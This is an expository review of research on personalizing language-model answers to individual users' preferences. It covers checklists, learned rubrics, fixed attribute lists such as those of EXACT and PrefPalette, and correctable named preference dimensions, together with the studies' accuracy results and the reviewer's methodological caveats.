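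Training clearly changes what the generator writes. GPT-5 scored checklists on their similarity to reference checklists that GPT-4o had written knowing the users' choices. The trained 3B generator scored 3.81, compared with 2.70 for an untrained 3B model and 3.54 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores don't measure how many points of accuracy came from training.

No ablation isolates the effect of adapting the checklist to each question. That would require a version of P-Check that writes one weighted checklist per user and applies it to everything the user asks. The earlier test with ideal checklists and personas can't isolate this effect either, because GPT-4o wrote each ideal checklist after seeing how the same user judged other answers to the same question, and a working system rarely has that evidence.

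### Correcting a list that lasts for one question

Seo and Lee describe a user who usually liked direct, factual answers on social issues. The user asked whether animals go to heaven or hell, and chose an answer that began "I would say they go to a happy place." P-Check's two essential items were a clear statement that there is no scientific consensus and an explanation of the lack of evidence. Across all six weighted items, the chosen answer scored 8.5 and the rejected one, a neutral refusal to take a view, scored 20.1.

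The user could find this mistake quickly, since both faulty items are at the top of the list with their scores beside them. But P-Check writes a new checklist for the next question, so deleting the items would correct only this prediction. A lasting correction would have to be made in the general description, perhaps as "wants facts about social issues but a personal answer about matters of belief". The user would be editing prose and relying on the generator to apply it well, and nobody tested whether such edits work.

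Other items give the user little to correct because most people would agree with them. The checklist for a question about the band Guns N' Roses, for example, included clear, organized presentation and several distinct facts. Seo and Lee also acknowledge that some preferences, such as those about pacing or the feel of a text, are hard to state as explicit criteria.

### Raw profiles and inferred rubric aspects

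Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models do better with a user's raw history or with a short list inferred from it. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question has about five rubric aspects, which are points that a good answer for that user should cover, based on what the user said they needed. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the aspects and another to avoid them.

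The models judged these pairs with no profile, with a raw profile, or with rubric aspects that a trained planner had inferred from the profile and the current question. The raw profile contained the user's ten most relevant past questions and the details the user had given. Adding it made the models less accurate than they were with no profile. The inferred aspects consistently recovered this loss and often raised accuracy above the no-profile level.

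This favours short criteria over raw history, but not necessarily over a persona paragraph. Most reward models learn from a question and an answer, so ten old questions are an unfamiliar input as well as a long one. The planner was also trained on thousands of other questions with known aspects, so it may have learned what people generally want from an answer. For a question about a problem at work, one aspect in the benchmark was communication with the supervisor, which would be sensible advice for almost anyone. A fourth condition, with aspects inferred from the question alone, would show what the profile added.

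Raw profiles sometimes help. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of personalized reward model, information about the user raised accuracy in 12 of 15 tests with an 8B Llama model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3B one. One method, PAL, gained 7.4 points on lifestyle questions with the 8B model but lost 6.1 with the 3B model.

With the true aspects in its prompt, Gemini-3-Flash picked the right answer 97.8 to 99.1% of the time, compared with 72.4 to 75.9% when given only the question and the answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the hard part is inferring what the user wants, which agrees with Seo and Lee's finding about ideal checklists. However, the score with the true aspects is near-perfect partly because the same model wrote the answers to follow or avoid those aspects.

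The chosen and rejected answers also differ in ways other than personal fit. Human raters scored the chosen answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of function words, such as "the" and "of", distinguished chosen from rejected answers with 61 to 65% accuracy. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out a shortcut based on style, but it is well above chance.

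### Rubrics for recognising a user's own writing

Each of P-Check's criteria applies to only one question, but a rubric for a person's writing can apply to many texts. The user could therefore correct it once and keep the correction. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write such rubrics from a person's Amazon reviews, Reddit posts or news headlines. Each rubric is a single criterion that a text either meets or fails.

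The PARL system first checks each candidate criterion against the texts it came from. In the strictest setting, it keeps a criterion only if all of those texts meet it, whereas PROSE would keep a statement with a high enough average.

A criterion can pass this check and still be useless. "Uses complete sentences" may fit every review that Daniel has written, along with nearly everyone else's. PARL therefore uses reinforcement learning to reward rubrics that tell the user's next text, y, from several imitations written by language models:

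Γ = σ(κ(S(y) − S(y₁))) × … × σ(κ(S(y) − S(yₘ))).

S is the average score of a text on the user's rubrics, y₁ to yₘ are the imitations, and κ controls how much a small lead counts. If κ is 10, Daniel's review scores 0.9, and two imitations score 0.7 and 0.5, the factors are 0.88 and 0.98, and the reward is their product, 0.86. If the better imitation also scored 0.9, its factor would be 0.5, and that alone would lower the reward to 0.49.

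Qiu and colleagues tested two versions. PARL-B rewards only the margin by which the user's own text outscores the imitations, and PARL-A also rewards a high score for the user's own text. Each cell below gives the percentage of the users' own texts that met all their rubrics, followed by the percentage for the most successful kind of imitation.

| Rubric writer | Reviews | Reddit posts | Headlines |
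|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B model | 93.1 / 93.0 | 89.2 / 89.9 | 80.4 / 81.6 |
| Untrained 235B model | 79.4 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 83.6 | 76.5 / 78.7 |
| 8B model rewarded only for fitting the user's text | 100.0 / 100.0 | 95.4 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| PARL-A | 93.1 / 90.5 | 84.8 / 77.0 | 83.2 / 81.4 |
| PARL-B | 93.0 / 92.7 | 86.0 / 82.4 | 80.4 / 75.0 |

The untrained models also wrote separate, checkable criteria, but these were almost useless for telling the user's text from the best imitation. A system that looks only for statements that fit the user can learn to write criteria that nearly any text would meet, as the third row shows. PARL's leads of 0.3 to 7.8 points are small, but its rubrics easily ruled out text written without any information about the user. Only 22 to 33% of those texts met all of PARL-A's criteria.

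All the competing texts came from language models, so the results don't show whether the rubrics can distinguish Daniel's reviews from his sister's. A criterion that captured a general difference between human and machine writing, such as more abrupt endings, could earn a high reward without being personal. Training on imitations makes this a real risk because it never penalizes a criterion that fits every human writer.

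In the ablations on Amazon reviews, removing the check against the user's past texts cut PARL-A's lead from 2.6 points to 1.1, and the share of users with at least one valid rubric fell from 99.3% to 90.5%. Verification made very little difference in PROSE, whose measure of text quality did not account for false statements. Qiu and colleagues count a text as a failure if it misses even one criterion, so a single false criterion can make the user's own writing fail. The two results fit the idea that verification matters more when errors do more harm, although the systems differ in many other ways.

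Qiu and colleagues also gave a 235B judge the same past texts without rubrics and had it rate how well each new text suited the user. It did reasonably well on reviews, but it rated some generic model texts above the user's own Reddit posts and found no clear difference on headlines. PARL's list did better than raw examples in this comparison, but only after training. The judge had no such training, and the untrained lists in the table did no better than chance against the best imitations.

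### Preferences that change over time

If Nadia asked all five factual questions in spring and all five explanatory ones in autumn, her ten choices could also mean that her taste changed from short answers to long ones. The record would fit both explanations equally well. Her choice on a factual question in autumn, or on a repeat of one of the old questions, would show which is right.

A list that counts every choice equally adapts slowly to a real change in preferences. If Nadia had chosen ten short answers before her taste changed, "prefers short answers" would still be right more often than wrong until she had chosen ten long ones. If the list counted only her last five choices, three long answers would be enough to reverse the balance. But five choices are weak evidence, so a system that counts only recent choices will also pick up more false preferences. PARL doesn't address this problem,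 because it assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, study revision more directly, though their rubrics have a different purpose. They train an assistant that keeps a short written memory of a user, updates it as conversations arrive and later answers questions from it. The rubrics help teach the assistant what to remember and don't describe which answers the user prefers. The finished assistant doesn't read them.

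Each rubric covers completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. A shared layer applies to every user, and a personal layer adds checks for problems the shared layer misses. For Malia, a simulated user whose tastes change often, the personal layer treats any preference older than two conversations as out of date. Maria's preferences are stable, so her rubric stays close to the shared layer.

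Training takes eight rounds. In each round, the assistant processes the conversations and answers questions, and a language model revises the rubrics by comparing runs that led to right and wrong answers. When a run succeeds, the system gives extra credit to the parts of the memory update that the rubric supports. It makes no such adjustment for failed runs, because it is harder to tell which part of an update caused a failure. When Han and colleagues applied the rubrics to failed runs as well, accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 57.2% on PersonaMem, a benchmark of simulated conversations with 20 personas.

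A rubric frozen after its first version led to much smaller gains over the eight rounds. Accuracy dipped in the third round, when the system added many personal checks, and recovered in the fourth. Because the rounds reuse the same conversations, the experiment shows that a rubric should be updated as the assistant improves, but not how to revise a user's profile as new choices arrive.

On PersonaMem's shorter histories, accuracy was 76.8% with both layers, 70.3% with only the shared layer and 66.5% with only the personal layer. Blocking useful personal checks from moving into the shared layer lowered accuracy to 54.1%. What the system learned about one persona evidently helped with others, and a purely personal rubric loses that benefit.

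The personal layer didn't help everyone. Han and colleagues divided the 20 personas into four groups by how often their preferences changed and how often they talked to the assistant. Personal rubrics helped stable users more than changeable ones. For users with fast-changing preferences and frequent conversations, adding personal rubrics lowered accuracy by 4.4 points compared with the shared rubric alone. Han and colleagues suggest that these users' preferences may change before the system collects enough reliable evidence about them. Changeable users may also share a problem, outdated preferences, that the shared rubric already covers.

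The 4.4-point loss may be only two answers. The overall scores of 76.8% and 70.3% fit 142 and 130 correct answers out of 185. If the group results come from the same test and the groups are about equal in size, each group has around five simulated personas and 46 questions, so one answer is worth about 2.2 points.

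## Choosing from a fixed list of attributes: EXACT and PrefPalette

In P-Check and PARL, a language model writes each criterion in its own words. Yu and colleagues' system, EXACT, describes every user with words from the same list of 42 attributes, such as "Concise", "Formal", "Humor" and "Eco-friendly". PrefPalette, which models online communities, uses a list of 19.

### What a fixed list gains and loses

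A shared list of attributes lets a developer compare users. If a system records that Ruth "prefers answers under 100 words" and that Daniel "dislikes padding", it is hard to tell whether they want the same thing. With a shared list, both profiles might contain "Concise", and the developer can count how many other users have that attribute to estimate how likely a new user is to have it.

A fixed list also limits false discoveries. Because the list was drawn up before Ruth chose anything, its attributes can't be worded to fit her choices, as statements written freely by a model can. Its length gives the number of candidates, which a correction for multiple tests requires and which is unknown when a model writes freely. Still, if none of the 42 attributes were related to a user's choices, about two of them would agree with at least eight choices out of ten by chance.

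A fixed list leaves out some preferences. "Concise" captures Ruth's taste for short answers but not her limit of 100 words. "Direct" is close to a matter-of-fact tone, and "Analytic" might stand for exact figures. "Eco-friendly" would be a guess about why she repairs things, and no attribute covers hearing both sides of a personal decision. EXACT also can't record a dislike, since it can add "Exclamatory" to a prompt but has no attribute for the opposite.

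These gaps matter in practice. PRISM's participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, creativity and safety, before they rated any responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared text measures of these attributes with features the survey left out, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals. The omitted features were at least as strongly associated with people's ratings of responses.

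Longer lists seem to help. *PrefReward* (2026) reports better personalised text with 41 preference labels than with coarser sets of 5 or 10. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the source of EXACT's list, reports that about 40 attributes predicted choices better than five from an existing data set (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). But even the best five of *Drift*'s own attributes did better than those five, so the choice of attributes, or the way the system scores them, also matters. A program can also discover the dimensions for a particular domain, as in *From Weights to Words*.

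### How EXACT selects attributes

1. EXACT takes one of the user's past comparisons and tries adding different attributes to the prompt. For each set, a language model calculates how probable the chosen and rejected responses are.
2. It keeps the attributes that most favour the chosen response, three by default, and stores them with the prompt. If the same prompt occurs in several comparisons, it stores only the highest-scoring set.
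3. When the user asks something new, EXACT converts the question into a vector and finds the most similar past prompt.
4. It adds that prompt's attributes to the new question in a line such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic", and the language model writes an answer.

For a prompt x, a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the score of a set of attributes A is

F(A) = log(π(c given x and A) / π(c given x)) − log(π(r given x and A) / π(r given x)).

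EXACT looks for the set of at most k attributes with the highest F(A). POPI's reward is based on the same difference, but EXACT searches a list instead of training a model to write summaries.

EXACT uses a greedy search to choose three attributes from 42. It scores each attribute alone and keeps the best, then twice adds whichever remaining attribute raises the score most. This takes 42 + 41 + 40 = 123 scores, while scoring every possible set of three would take 11,480.

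Suppose the list had only three attributes and EXACT had to choose two for Ruth's question about the wine stain. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Attributes in the prompt | Change in log-probability of the chosen answer | Change for the rejected answer | F(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | +6 | −9 | 15 |
| Direct | +7 | −6 | 13 |
| Analytic | +5 | −1 | 6 |
| Concise, Direct | +8 | −9 | 17 |
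| Concise, Analytic | +10 | −10 | 20 |

EXACT picks "Concise" first because it has the highest score alone. "Direct" has the second-highest, but adding it to "Concise" raises the score by only 2 points because both favour the shorter answer. Adding "Analytic" instead raises it by 5, so EXACT stores "Concise, Analytic". The search never scores "Direct" and "Analytic" together. If that pair scored 22, EXACT would have reached 91% of the best possible score.

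Yu and colleagues measured this loss by comparing the greedy search with a full search on one data set. The greedy search reached 90 to 97% of the best score, depending on the language model. They also prove a lower limit on the greedy search's score, but the proof assumes that adding an attribute never reduces the score, which might not hold if attributes contradict each other.

### Different attributes for different prompts

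If Ruth asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, EXACT will probably retrieve the carpet question and prompt for a concise, analytic answer. If she asks whether her father should sell his house, it will probably retrieve the question about the care home, whose attributes may be different. Her preference for short answers can therefore apply to the first question and not the second without anyone writing down the condition. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that ask about preferences, describes a similar shift in a user who may want less jargon during her own medical emergency.

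EXACT had stored eight past prompts for one user, but it retrieved only two of them across all ten test prompts. One had the attributes "Formal, Concise, Principled" and the other had "Concise, Emotion, Base". Yu and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the user's preferences change with the topic. But EXACT fitted each set to a single comparison. The differences between two responses usually vary from pair to pair, so the sets would probably differ even if the user's taste never changed.

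This is the attribution problem again, and EXACT has no verification step to reduce it. The fixed list limits which attributes it can propose, but EXACT doesn't test whether "Principled" also fits the user's other choices. It therefore loses much of the protection against false discoveries that a fixed list could provide.

In a second proof supporting retrieval, Yu and colleagues show that a system can identify a new prompt's topic if prompts form well-separated topics and each topic has enough past prompts. The proof is about the vectors that represent prompts, so it doesn't show that a person's preferences are the same throughout a topic.

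### Accuracy and text quality

Yu and colleagues compared EXACT with three baselines on PRISM and on a set of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The first baseline puts the user's past choices in the prompt as examples. The second, Drift, uses the same kind of attributes as EXACT but gives each user one fixed set of weights. The third trains a separate reward model for each user. The table shows held-out accuracy.

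| Data and model | In-context examples | Drift | Reward model per user | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Llama 8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
| PRISM, Gemma 9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| PRISM, Qwen 7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 8B | 57.5% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| Summaries, Gemma 9B | 63.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 7B | 54.0% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 60.3% |

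EXACT came first in five of the six tests. None of the baselines used a persona paragraph, so the results favour short attributes over raw examples but don't show how short attributes compare with connected prose.

The PRISM results need particular caution. Each run used ten users with about 20 comparisons each and set aside a fifth of these for testing, or around 40 choices. With so few, chance alone should give accuracy a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points across runs. The published standard deviations are about 1 point or less, which is hard to explain if each run sampled new users.

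The test choices may also have been too similar to the training ones. PRISM often has several comparisons for the same prompt. Yu and colleagues shuffled each user's comparisons before splitting them, and they don't mention keeping comparisons for the same prompt together. When EXACT looks for the most similar past prompt, it could therefore find the test prompt itself and reuse attributes fitted to it, perhaps even to one of the same responses.

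Chen, Zheng and Zhu found far smaller gains when they used all of PRISM. Adding personal information to a model of what people like in general raised held-out accuracy by at most 0.13 points, whereas a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they cared about length and some other features, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well. These results make EXACT's gains of 7 to 12 points over in-context examples surprising, but they don't refute them, because the two studies used different methods.

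In a separate test on the summaries, retrieval raised EXACT's accuracy by 6.5 to 8.8 points over using one set of attributes for every prompt. That single set had the highest score in training, so it may have fitted one comparison especially well. A set chosen to fit all of a user's comparisons together would be a fairer baseline.

Accuracy generally rose as the number of attributes increased from one to five and then levelled off. Yu and colleagues suggest that extra attributes may be redundant or conflict slightly, partly because the prompt doesn't indicate which ones matter most.

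Gemini-3-Flash judged text quality by reading a user's past choices and comparing each method's summary with one the same model wrote without personalization. EXACT won 73.8% of these comparisons with Llama, 78.2% with Gemma and 72.1% with Qwen. The best baseline won 68.3%, 67.3% and 71.3%. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the margin of error is about 7 points, and only the lead with Gemma clearly exceeds it.

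### How many comparisons the weights need

Yu and colleagues varied the number of attributes but not the number of comparisons. Kim and colleagues varied the number of comparisons for Drift from 10 to 500, using simulated users. With 50 comparisons, Drift was more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on 500. Drift improved sharply up to 100 comparisons and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues also tested it on six people from PRISM who had each made more than 50 choices. With 40 comparisons for training, which few real users provide, Drift still made useful predictions, while the reward models were close to guessing.

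Drift needs little data partly because its weights are so simple. For each attribute, it adds up how much the attribute favoured the chosen responses over the rejected ones. If d is the list of these totals, the weights are

p = d / ‖d‖,

where dividing by the length of d only sets the overall scale. Each weight therefore depends on that attribute's own record, apart from the scale. This means that Drift can count overlapping attributes, such as "Direct" and "Concise", twice. EXACT's search handles overlap better, because a second attribute gets credit only for what it adds to the first.

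Drift can give an attribute a negative weight, so unlike EXACT, it can record dislikes. For one PRISM user, who used language models only for learning a language, the weights were 1.46 for "concise", −1.19 for "old-fashioned" and −1.10 for "exclamatory".

### PrefPalette: rewriting one attribute at a time

EXACT relies on what a language model has already learned about the meaning of "Concise" or "Formal". *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to recognise each attribute. Nine of its attributes concern style and manner, such as formality, humour and empathy. The other ten are broad human values, such as tradition, security and achievement.

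A large Llama model rewrites a Reddit comment at five levels of one attribute, for example from least to most supportive. It is supposed to keep the meaning and every other attribute the same. Any two versions form a training pair, and it is already known which has more of the attribute, so nobody has to rate the comments by hand. This produces 680,000 pairs per attribute from 68,000 comments. A small model then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn to give the version with more of the attribute a higher score. On new rewrites, these predictors identified that version at least 98.4% of the time.

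Another model learns which attributes matter in each community. It reads a post and a comment, and an attention mechanism gives each attribute a weight:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₁₉)).

Here eᵢ measures how relevant attribute i seems to that post and comment, and the 19 weights add up to 1. The model combines the predictors' internal representations according to these weights, adds the result to its own representation of the text, and turns the sum into a single score. It learns from pairs of comments on the same platform, treating the one with more net upvotes as the community's choice.

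The table shows average accuracy over 45 communities. ValueScope is an earlier model that also uses information about when people posted.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training on the votes | 57.9% |
| Reward model trained on the text alone | 80.9% |
| ValueScope | 83.7% |
| Attribute scores added to the text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues report a 46.6% relative improvement over GPT-4o, a gain of 27 percentage points, but GPT-4o hadn't learned from the votes. PrefPalette without any attributes scored 83.7%, so the attributes added only 1.2 points. They helped more in some communities. In one about humour, the nine style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, and adding the ten values lowered it to 91.4%.

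None of this tests personalisation for one user. Thousands of votes from a community can support a complex model, but Ruth has made only three choices. A community's average may also hide disagreement among its members.

### Controlled rewrites and the attribution problem

A controlled rewrite could separate the possible reasons for Ruth's first choice, such as length, tone and exact figures. The system would rewrite the effusive answer in a matter-of-fact tone, keeping the same length and content, and ask her to choose between the two versions. If only the tone had changed, any consistent preference would have to be due to tone.

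PrefPalette doesn't go this far. It uses rewritten comments to train its predictors to recognise supportiveness, but nobody votes on those rewrites. The votes are on ordinary comments, which differ in many ways at once. So the method helps with recognising an attribute but doesn't establish which attribute earned the votes.

Rewrites are also rarely perfect. In PrefPalette's example, the neutral version of a comment has 18 words and the most supportive version has 49. A predictor trained on many such pairs might partly learn to treat long comments as supportive, and its high accuracy on other rewrites by the same model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

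Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured this problem while studying reward models. They wanted the average effect of one attribute on a score R:

effect = average of R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)),

where y(1) and y(0) are versions of a response with and without the attribute and are otherwise identical. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model cared about the first letter.

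The solution is to rewrite the review a second time so that it begins with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite contains the typos, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, as one would expect for the first letter of a review.

PrefPalette's training pairs have some of the same protection, since both comments in a pair are rewrites and changes common to all rewrites cancel out. But unwanted changes cancel only if they are the same in both directions. If making an answer effusive lengthens it and making it matter-of-fact shortens it, a second rewrite won't remove the difference in length. A system testing Ruth's taste in tone would also have to check word counts. Ruth would have to judge the new pairs, because her existing choices don't include them.

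### Reading the attributes

EXACT's profile is easy to read. Beside the carpet question, Ruth would see "Concise, Analytic", and she could delete a word or choose another from the list. Her change would affect the next answer that used that entry, because the words go directly into the prompt. But she might have to make the same correction beside several other questions. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether users can make such corrections.

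Single words are also ambiguous. "Engineer", for example, could refer to the reader, the writer or the subject. EXACT picks words for their effect on the model's probabilities, so a word like "base", which appeared in one user's set, can score well without describing any preference.

PrefPalette's attributes have clear names too, but its weights are harder to interpret. They are always positive, so a high weight for sarcasm doesn't show whether a community likes or dislikes sarcasm. Each weight applies to a predictor's internal representation, a long list of numbers that may contain other information about the comment. A weight of 0.3 for formality therefore doesn't mean that formality accounts for 30% of the prediction.

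Li and colleagues checked a few weights against people's ratings of comments. In a history community, the model gave high weight to verbosity and stimulation, but these attributes correlated with votes at only 0.12 and 0.10. Two attributes with low weights, security and power, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. The attributes with higher weights did have higher correlations, but each figure is based on 100 pairs of comments, except the one for verbosity, which they measured by counting characters. With 100 pairs, a correlation would need to be about 0.2 to be distinguishable from zero.

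Users may not be able to correct a weight either. During training, PrefPalette increasingly hides the attribute information so that the finished model can work without the predictors. When it runs without them, it calculates no attribute weights for a user to change.

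## Named preference dimensions that users can correct: From Weights to Words

Unlike PrefPalette, the method from Wojtowicz and colleagues is built around weights that users can change. It describes the options in a domain with ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films, and gives each person a weight for every dimension. After each choice, the person sees what the system has inferred and can dispute it. In experiments with about 900 people, the researchers tested whether these corrections improved predictions of the same people's choices.

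### Finding and naming the dimensions

The program starts with a collection of options from one domain, such as 100 films, each with a short written description. It doesn't need a record of what anyone chose.

1. It samples 100 pairs of options, some similar, some very different and some in between.
2. For each pair, a language model imagines a large and varied group of people choosing between the two options. It writes five reasons for picking each one. A reason has to be a general taste, such as a liking for satirical humour, and can't mention the options by name.
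3. The language model merges these 1,000 reasons into recurring themes and condenses the themes into named dimensions. Each dimension is one quality that an option can have more or less of.
4. An LLM judge decides which of two options has more of a given quality. It sees each pair in both orders, and the program ignores verdicts that change with the order. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the verdicts into a score for every option on that dimension.
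5. A separate model converts each option's description into an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each dimension, the program finds the direction in this space that best reproduces the judge's scores.

The direction for dimension k is the vector v that minimizes

Σ (sₖ(a) − v·φ(a))² + αₖ‖v‖²,

where the sum runs over the options, sₖ(a) is option a's score from the fourth step and φ(a) is its embedding. The last term keeps the numbers in v small. Without it, a vector of 4,096 numbers could fit the scores of 100 films perfectly and still be wrong about the next film.

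These are four of the dimensions that the program found:

| Domain | Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Emotional depth | Little character development, as in *Meet the Spartans* | Rich character development, as in *The Color Purple* |
| Films | Action intensity | Little physical conflict | Frequent, fast-paced conflict |
| Moral dilemmas | Privacy | Exposes personal matters to the public | Keeps them private |
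| Moral dilemmas | Social harmony | Puts personal goals first | Puts the group and its norms first |

Like EXACT's attributes, these dimensions exist before the user chooses anything, but Wojtowicz and colleagues can produce a new list for wine or moral dilemmas without writing it by hand. Building a list takes about four hours on four data-centre graphics processors.

### Reducing 4,096 differences to ten

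Let δ be the difference between the embeddings of two options, and let the columns of V be the ten directions. The projection

u = Vᵀδ

replaces 4,096 differences with ten, one for each dimension. A person's preferences are then ten weights, θ₁ to θ₁₀, and the predicted choice is

P(a chosen over b) = σ(θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀).

Suppose Ruth is choosing between a courtroom drama and a space adventure. The drama scores 0.6 higher on emotional depth and 0.8 lower on action. If her weights are 1.5 for emotional depth, −1 for action and zero for everything else, the drama leads by 1.5 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 1.7 points, which gives it an 85% chance of being chosen. The method can record dislikes because weights can be negative.

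Twenty choices are far too few to determine 4,096 weights, since countless sets of weights would fit them equally well. Ten weights are a more realistic target, but the projection discards any difference between films that doesn't lie along the ten directions. The film descriptions include the director and leading actors, but if Ruth picks films because of one actor, the system can only record that taste indirectly, through qualities that actor's films tend to share.

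### How a correction becomes part of the estimate

After each choice, the interface shows a statement for each of the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, adjusting for how much options vary on each dimension. Each statement uses one of five levels, which for films are "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". If Ruth picks a film with far more emotional depth than the other, she sees "You love emotional depth".

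The statement is based on that single choice. It describes a difference between the two films as one of Ruth's tastes, so at this stage the attribution problem has not been reduced. Ruth's response shows which differences mattered to her.

The researchers tried two kinds of response. In the simpler one, Ruth affirms the statement or removes it. An affirmed statement adds a number to her record, with a larger number for "love" than for "like", and a removed statement adds zero. Suppose emotional depth comes up four times, with these invented values:

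| Statement | Ruth's response | Value |
|---|---|---|
| You love emotional depth | Affirms | 0.6 |
| You love emotional depth | Affirms | 0.6 |
| You like emotional depth | Affirms | 0.2 |
| You love emotional depth | Removes | 0 |

The mean is 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. This becomes the entry for emotional depth in the prior, a list of her weights estimated from her corrections alone.

The removed statement lowers the estimate because the total is divided by four instead of three. That is right if Ruth meant that she doesn't care about emotional depth. If she only meant that it wasn't why she picked this film, the other three responses would give a better estimate, 0.47. The interface can't distinguish the two meanings.

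In the other version, Ruth can move the statement to any of the five levels. If she changed the fourth statement to "You prefer to skip emotional depth", its value would be −0.6, and the mean would fall to 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. This lets users reverse a mistaken inference rather than only cancel it by removing the statement.

The values in the prior are on a much smaller scale than the weights. The program therefore estimates the weights from Ruth's choices alone, then scales the prior to the same length. If the choice-based weights had a length of 3 and the prior had a length of 0.5, the program would multiply every entry in the prior by 6, so 0.35 would become 2.1.

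This rescaling keeps the proportions between dimensions but loses the overall strength of the corrections. Suppose Ruth removed every statement except one mild "like" for humour. Her prior would be very short before rescaling, but afterwards it would be as long as anyone else's and consist entirely of humour. The formula would turn her mild liking into a strong preference.

The final weights are the θ that minimizes

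−Σ log σ(uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here uₜ is the projected difference on choice t, the chosen option minus the rejected one, and θ̄ is the rescaled prior. The first term is small when the weights make Ruth's choices probable. The second grows as the weights move away from zero, which makes the program less likely to infer strong tastes from a few choices. The third grows as the weights move away from her corrections. A larger μ gives the corrections more influence, and setting μ to zero removes their influence. The calculation is fast enough to run in a web browser while the user waits.

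### Two experiments with about 450 people each

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited participants online. In one experiment, 450 people read pairs of actions from everyday moral dilemmas and chose the one that was "more ethical or understandable". In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch at that moment. Each person made 20 choices. Each domain had ten dimensions.

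The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group only made choices, another could affirm or remove the three statements after each choice, and the third could choose a level for each statement. To measure held-out accuracy, the program estimated each person's weights from all but one of their choices, predicted the missing choice, and repeated this for every choice. The table gives the gain in held-out accuracy, in percentage points.

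| Group | Comparison | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Named dimensions against a random projection | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Affirm or remove | Named dimensions with corrections against the same dimensions without them | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choose a level | Named dimensions with corrections against the same dimensions without them | +2.3 | +2.6 |

One choice out of 20 is five percentage points, so the named dimensions got about one and a half more choices right per person than the random projection, and choosing levels added about another half. All the differences were statistically significant except the −0.7.

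The random projection was an easy baseline to beat. It also reduced 4,096 differences to ten, but along random directions, which together capture about 0.24% of the variation between options on average, while the named ones captured about 15%. The researchers drew the random directions only once for each domain and used them for every participant, so the size of the gain depends partly on that draw.

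Principal components are a tougher comparison. They are the directions along which the options vary most, whatever those directions mean. The named dimensions captured only 58% as much variation as the same number of principal components on dilemmas and 47% as much on films, yet they predicted choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. This is the more convincing evidence that the named dimensions describe things people care about. Restricting the model to dimensions that people can read does not seem to have reduced its accuracy in these two domains.

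Neither experiment included a persona paragraph. The models compared were all sets of numerical weights, so the results concern which dimensions to use and whether corrections help. A language model could have written a paragraph from the same 20 choices and used it to predict the rest, but the researchers didn't try this.

### How much the corrections add

The gains from corrections depended heavily on the settings. During the experiments, the program used fixed values of λ and μ. Afterwards, the researchers searched for better values, using four fifths of the participants to choose them and the remaining fifth to measure the gain. The table above comes from this search. With the original settings, the gains were smaller:

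| Group | Dilemmas, original settings | Dilemmas, after the search | Films, original settings | Films, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +1.8 | +4.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Choose a level | +1.1 | +2.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |

Of the four gains with the original settings, only the 1.8 was statistically significant. On dilemmas, the search usually returned a smaller μ than the experiment had used, which suggests that the original program gave the corrections too much weight.

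The 4.5-point gain may be too high, and a gain of about two points on dilemmas seems safer to rely on. In a separate analysis, the researchers held λ at 0.01, tried many values of μ and several ways of turning levels into numbers, and reported the best result on the same people. This should overstate the gain, yet the best gain from affirming and removing was only 2.5 points. The search that produced the 4.5-point gain also varied λ, usually lowering it to 0.001. With such a weak penalty, a model that learns only from choices is more likely to fit noise in them. If the model without corrections used the same λ, some of the 4.5 points may come from a worse baseline rather than from better information.

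Corrections may also leak the choices that the program is meant to predict. The interface bases each statement on the option that the person picked, so a correction partly reveals the choice. When the program hides a choice to predict it, it should also hide the corrections tied to that choice, but Wojtowicz and colleagues don't mention doing this. Affirming and removing statements produced no gain on films, which suggests that any leak had little effect there.

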